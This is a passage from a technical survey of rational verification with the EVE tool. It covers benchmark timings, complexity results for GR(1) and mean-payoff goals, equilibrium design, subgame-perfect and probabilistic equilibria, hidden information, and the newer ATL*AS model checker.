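The third experiment tested how EVE copes with larger models. Two robots start at opposite corners of a square grid, and each wants to reach the other's starting corner. They move one cell at a time, horizontally or vertically, around randomly placed obstacles. The E-Nash question is whether some equilibrium keeps them from ever occupying the same cell at the same time. Gutierrez and colleagues ran EVE on five random grids of each size, from 3 × 3 with 3 obstacles to 10 × 10 with 45. The table gives averages for some of the sizes:

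| Grid | Bits per coordinate | States in the parity game | Non-Emptiness | E-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 2 | 60 | 0.44 s | 1.2 s |
| 4 × 4 | 2 | 156 | 0.98 s | 1.6 s |
| 5 × 5 | 3 | 376 | 4.7 s | 23 s |
| 8 × 8 | 3 | 1,963 | 51 s | 121 s |
| 9 × 9 | 4 | 2,256 | 101 s | 6,003 s |
| 10 × 10 | 4 | 3,657 | 211 s | 6,871 s |

These grids are easy games because the rules as described do not let one robot block the other. Each robot can pursue its goal as if it were alone, so an equilibrium always exists. The running times therefore reflect time spent building and searching the models more than time spent resolving conflict between players.

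The time for E-Nash jumps about 50-fold between the 8 × 8 and 9 × 9 grids, although the parity game has only 15 per cent more states and the time for Non-Emptiness doubles. The jump occurs because SRML variables are true or false, so the model stores each coordinate as a binary number. Three bits are enough for the coordinates 0 to 7, but a ninth row and column require a fourth. The no-collision property compares the robots' positions bit by bit, so it grows from 12 variables to 16, and the number of combinations of their values rises from 4,096 to 65,536. According to Gutierrez and colleagues, the extra time goes into building the automaton for this longer formula. A smaller jump occurs between 4 × 4 and 5 × 5, where the coordinates go from two bits to three. From 9 × 9 to 10 × 10 the number of bits stays the same, and the time rises by only 14 per cent.

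Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that EVE's bottleneck is turning the LTL formulas and the SRML description into a parity game, as the theory predicts. Finding an equilibrium in that game is comparatively fast. Users can check this on the two protocols and the three-player game with scripts in the code repository, *Equilibrium Verification Environment*. The scripts separately time reading the input, constructing the game and running PGSolver.

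## What EVE leaves out, and easier or broader versions of the problem

EVE spends most of its time turning LTL formulas and SRML descriptions into parity games, so one way to speed up rational verification is to allow only goals that need no such translation. Other work adds features that EVE leaves out, including numerical payoffs, chance, hidden information and stricter definitions of rationality. Some of these additions require little extra computation, while others make the problem impossible to solve in general.

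### Simpler goals

General Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), is the part of LTL that consists of formulas of the form

(G F ψ1 ∧ … ∧ G F ψm) → (G F θ1 ∧ … ∧ G F θn).

Here ∧ stands for "and", → for "if … then", and each ψ and θ is a formula without temporal operators that describes a single state. The whole formula means that if every ψ holds infinitely often, so does every θ. For example, a print server could have the goal of printing infinitely often provided that paper arrives infinitely often. The gossip managers' goal, G F ¬s1, is a GR(1) formula with no condition before the arrow. F p is not a GR(1) formula, because the truth of a GR(1) formula never depends on a finite beginning of the run. A modeller can still express this goal by adding a variable that becomes true when p first holds and stays true, then requiring that variable to be true infinitely often.

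*On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) keeps the outline of EVE's algorithm for such goals but replaces each player's automaton with two counters. One counter advances each time the next formula in the list ψ1 to ψm holds, and starts again after ψm. The other does the same for θ1 to θn. A run fails the goal only if the ψ counter completes infinitely many rounds and the θ counter does not, which makes the goal a Streett condition with a single pair. For a goal with two ψs and three θs, the counters multiply the number of states by at most 12. An algorithm can then compute the player's punishment region in polynomial time.

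The remaining step is to find a run that satisfies the property φ and the goals of the players assumed to succeed. The difficulty of this step depends on the language of φ, as the table shows for E-Nash. The table also includes mean-payoff goals, in which players maximise their long-run average payoff.

| Players' goals | Property φ | Complexity of E-Nash |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
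| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | fixed-parameter tractable |
| Mean payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| Mean payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |

PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with polynomial memory, possibly in exponential time. NP contains those for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. "Fixed-parameter tractable" here means that the running time is polynomial for any fixed number of players but exponential in that number. For A-Nash the classes are the same, except that NP becomes coNP, where a program can check a counterexample in polynomial time. Non-Emptiness is fixed-parameter tractable for GR(1) goals and NP-complete for mean-payoff goals.

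With an LTL property φ, E-Nash is at least as hard as ordinary model checking. If every player's goal is always true, every run belongs to an equilibrium, so E-Nash amounts to checking whether φ holds on some run.

These improvements apply to games written out in full as graphs, but an SRML text can be exponentially shorter than its graph. Rajasekaran and Vardi (2025) point out in *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* that the transition table grows exponentially with the number of agents, so an algorithm that takes exponential time in the size of the table may take doubly exponential time in the number of agents.

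GR(1) would probably help EVE most with long, complicated goals. In the gossip and replica-control tests, the goals already had very small automata, and running times rose mainly because the number of players increased. Gutierrez and colleagues leave a practical implementation of their GR(1) method to future work.

### Goals that players can meet by degrees

EVE's players cannot prefer a quick delivery to a slow one, or many downloads to a few. In a mean-payoff game, each player receives a whole-number payoff in every state and tries to maximise its long-run average. A player whose payoffs alternate between −1 and 2 has an average of 1/2.

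For these games, the algorithm in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* computes a punishment value for each player in each state, which is the highest average the player can secure when all the others play against it. A punishment region is not enough because it only separates success from failure. A player has no reason to deviate from a run if its average on the run is at least as high as its punishment value in every state it could reach by changing one action along the way. If this holds for every player, the run belongs to an equilibrium.

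If the property is in GR(1), the algorithm looks for a suitable cycle by solving linear programs (systems of linear equations and inequalities). Each program has one variable per edge of the graph, which represents how often the cycle uses that edge. The constraints require the cycle to enter each state as often as it leaves it, give every player a high enough average, and visit or avoid the states that matter for the property.

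Numerical payoffs also make it possible to measure the players' welfare as a group. Gutierrez and colleagues measure it by the sum of all players' payoffs and by the payoff of the worst-off player. To handle the sum, they add a dummy player whose actions have no effect and whose payoff in each state is the total of everyone else's. Deciding whether some equilibrium satisfies φ and reaches a given level of welfare is PSPACE-complete for LTL properties and NP-complete for GR(1), the same as for E-Nash without the welfare condition. *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2025) studies similar questions for players whose goals are either met or not.

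The problem is much harder with some other kinds of payoff. In an energy game, a player gains and spends a resource and loses if its store ever falls below zero. In the doctoral thesis *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (academic year 2024–2025), Brice proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether such a game has a Nash equilibrium with payoffs in a given range.

### Changing the incentives

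A designer who finds that a system has undesirable equilibria may be able to change what the agents want. *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2024) calls this equilibrium design. In a mean-payoff game, an outside party, the principal, distributes a limited budget of extra payoffs among players and states to try to make the players' equilibria satisfy a temporal property.

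In one of their examples, two robots on a grid of three by two squares each travel back and forth forever between a pair of opposite corners. A robot loses 1 for each move and earns 3 when it reaches the next corner. The shortest trip takes two moves, through either of the middle squares, so a robot that always takes a shortest trip averages 1/2 per move. If both robots always use the same middle square, they keep meeting there, but neither can raise its average by switching, so this is an equilibrium.

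The principal can prevent this by giving one robot an extra unit of payoff whenever it reaches a corner through a particular middle square. Its average payoff on that route rises to 1, and it settles there in every equilibrium. A similar bonus steers the other robot through the other square. The robots might still meet a few times at the start, because a finite number of early steps doesn't affect a long-run average.

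The problem has two versions. In weak implementation, the principal needs a reward scheme within the budget for which at least one equilibrium satisfies the property. In strong implementation, the scheme must also be within the budget, but the game must have an equilibrium and every equilibrium must satisfy the property. Both are PSPACE-complete for LTL properties, so designing the incentives is in the same complexity class as checking the equilibria of a given mean-payoff game. For GR(1) properties, weak implementation is NP-complete, while strong implementation is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class one level above NP that most computer scientists believe to be harder.

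Even a small budget allows many schemes. With two players, ten states and a budget of 5, the formula that Gutierrez and colleagues derive gives 53,130 schemes. Their budget counts each bonus once per player and state, however often the player collects it, so it measures how much the principal changes the game rather than what the principal would pay out over time.

### Threats that nobody would carry out

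EVE checks that the other players could punish a player who deviates, but not that they would want to. Suppose player 1 can enter a market or stay out. If player 1 stays out, only player 2 achieves its goal. If player 1 enters, player 2 can either fight, which makes both fail, or share the market, which makes both succeed. EVE would accept an equilibrium in which player 1 stays out because player 2 would fight, even though player 2 would do better by sharing if player 1 did enter.

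Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such empty threats by requiring the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including those the strategies would never produce. In the market game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium, player 1 enters and player 2 shares.

A threat can be credible even if carrying it out means the punisher misses its goal. In the file-sharing game, agent 1 threatens to only download if agent 2 stops uploading. If agent 2 also only downloads from then on, agent 1 could gain nothing by uploading, so it has no reason to abandon the punishment.

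In the 2020 article on EVE, Gutierrez and colleagues defend Nash equilibrium as "a natural and appropriate starting point", not as the only reasonable choice, and suggest that a similar method could work for stricter concepts. Some of EVE's answers also hold for subgame-perfect equilibria, since every one of these is a Nash equilibrium. A "yes" to A-Nash means that the property holds in every Nash equilibrium, and therefore in every subgame-perfect one. A "no" to E-Nash means that no Nash equilibrium satisfies the property, so no subgame-perfect one does either. The opposite answers may not carry over, because they may depend on an empty threat.

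Subgame-perfect equilibrium, the stricter concept, is not always harder to check. Brice studies games in which one player moves at a time, and uses the term rational verification for a slightly different problem: checking whether one player, called Leader, has a fixed strategy that does well enough against every rational response by the others. For parity and mean-payoff games, this problem is coNP-complete whether "rational" means Nash or subgame-perfect equilibrium. Brice uses a self-driving car to show why it helps to assume the others are rational. The best strategy would be to leave the car locked in a garage if its designers had to assume that all other drivers might conspire to kill the passenger.

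In Chapter 8 of the thesis, Brice describes a flaw in this definition called the "temptation of chaos". A strategy counts as good if every rational response leads to an acceptable result, so it also counts as good if no rational response exists. In Brice's example, a mean-payoff game, Leader controls nothing and always receives 0. The game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium, so Leader's strategy counts as guaranteeing a payoff above 1.

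Brice fixes this by considering the responses that come closest to being rational. In an ε-subgame-perfect equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating after any history. The revised test uses the smallest ε for which such an equilibrium exists. In the example, that value is 1, and Leader's strategy correctly fails the test. For mean-payoff games, the revised problem is complete for Pᴺᴾ, the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time if it can get immediate answers to NP questions.

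Of the combinations of payoff and equilibrium that Brice examines for a fixed finite-memory strategy, only subgame-perfect equilibrium in mean-payoff games needs this repair. EVE's games differ because players move simultaneously, and some have no Nash equilibrium. Allowing small gains from deviating would not help, since each player's goal is either met or not, and a deviation therefore gains everything or nothing. The safeguard in EVE is to run Non-Emptiness first, which checks whether an equilibrium exists.

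Simultaneous moves are also a reason to use Nash equilibrium, as EVE does. If some history led to a single decisive round of matching pennies, the game could have no subgame-perfect equilibrium, even if no sensible player would let play reach that point. The game could still have a Nash equilibrium.

Neither concept protects against players who deviate together. Brice proposes strong secure equilibrium for protocols between parties who do not trust one another. In such an equilibrium, no group can harm an outsider without also harming one of its own members. Deciding whether a parity game has a strong secure equilibrium with payoffs in a given range is PSPACE-complete.

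### Chance and random choices

In EVE's models, nothing happens by chance and players do not randomise, so one-round matching pennies has no equilibrium. If Alice and Bob could each toss a fair coin to decide what to show, each would win half the time, and neither could do better by changing strategy.

Other programs handle chance, though they answer somewhat different questions. Gutierrez and colleagues mention PRISM-games, which constructs strategies for games with random events and gained support for equilibria shortly before their article appeared. They also mention UPPAAL, which finds approximate equilibria using statistical model checking, a method based on simulated runs.

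Exact answers are hard to obtain when play has no time limit. With some kinds of probabilistic information, the existence of a Nash equilibrium becomes undecidable, so no algorithm can give the right answer for every game. Brice reports that a related problem is undecidable even in games that pay out only at the end, if the players maximise their expected payoffs. It becomes NP-complete if all the players are either extremely risk-averse or extremely risk-seeking.

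Rajasekaran and Vardi avoid undecidability by fixing the number of steps in advance. Each agent tries to maximise its probability of reaching one of its target states, and both the system and the agents' strategies may involve chance. These games always have an equilibrium, which an algorithm can find by working backwards from the last step, so Non-Emptiness is trivial. They therefore study how to check whether a given set of strategies is an equilibrium, which the earlier Oxford tool EAGLE does for games without chance.

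Surprisingly, they found that checking for subgame-perfect equilibrium is in PSPACE, while checking for Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete and so probably harder, even though subgame-perfect equilibrium is the stricter requirement. In a game with a fixed end, strategies are subgame-perfect if no agent can gain by changing a single action after any history. An algorithm can test these changes separately, using the payoffs from the given strategies. To check for a Nash equilibrium, it has to find each agent's best complete alternative strategy, which may combine many changes. Rajasekaran and Vardi explain the gap similarly, saying that a computer can do much of the subgame-perfect check in parallel but has to do parts of the Nash check in sequence.

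### Hidden information

EVE also assumes that every player sees all past states and actions. This assumption is hard to drop in general, because whether a Nash equilibrium exists is undecidable for games with hidden information and more than two players. Gutierrez and colleagues planned to look for restricted kinds of hidden information that an extended version of their algorithm could handle. MCMAS avoids the difficulty by giving its players no memory.

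Another approach keeps perfect information but writes the limits on agents' knowledge into the rules of the game. *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) does this in a model of a cyberattack on five servers, with one attacker and two defenders. Each defender has a suspicion level from 0 to 2 for every server, based on what it observed when it monitored that server. The level determines which countermeasures the defender may take. The smallest budget that guaranteed a successful defence over ten steps ranged from 10 to 14 units across the four tested ways of turning observations into suspicion.

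These figures may be too optimistic. The rules limit what a defender may do, but its choice among the permitted actions can still depend on facts it should not know. For example, it could choose which server to monitor based on the attacker's actual location.

### Newer tools and the state of EVE

ATL\*AS, the program used in the cyberattack study, checks formulas of ATL\*, a logic for stating what a group of agents can guarantee whatever the others do. It represents sets of states symbolically, using the same kind of binary decision diagrams as MCMAS, instead of listing the states one by one. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli compared the two methods on systems whose runs end after a finite number of steps. The version that lists states took more than 27 hours on a model with nearly 500,000 states, while the symbolic version took less than an hour and a half on a model with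 over 3 million.

For infinite runs, ATL\*AS builds a parity game between the group and everyone else and solves it symbolically. The authors compared it with a version of MCMAS on a scheduling problem:

| Processes | States | ATL\*AS | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.94 s | 0.15 s |
| 4 | 49 | 3.17 s | 234 s |
| 6 | 257 | 21.4 s | 60,851 s |

They attribute the difference to a newer translation from LTL to automata, a faster algorithm for parity games and the simpler logic.

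The methods in ATL\*AS could probably speed up part of EVE's work, although ATL\*AS does not search for equilibria itself. Finding a punishment region means working out what all the players but one can guarantee, which is the kind of problem ATL\*AS solves. EVE would still need to search for a run that an equilibrium could produce. Long formulas would also remain a problem. In a test on finite runs with steadily longer formulas, all three translation programs that ATL\*AS uses ran out of resources at length 19.

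EVE is still available, but it depends on old software. According to the installation instructions in *Equilibrium Verification Environment*, it needs a version of OCaml, the language PGSolver is written in, between 4.03.0 and 4.07.0, and users with a newer version should switch back. These versions date from 2016 to 2018. The developers also offer a virtual machine with EVE already installed. They invite other researchers to propose new uses, though the experiments that come with the program are all their own.
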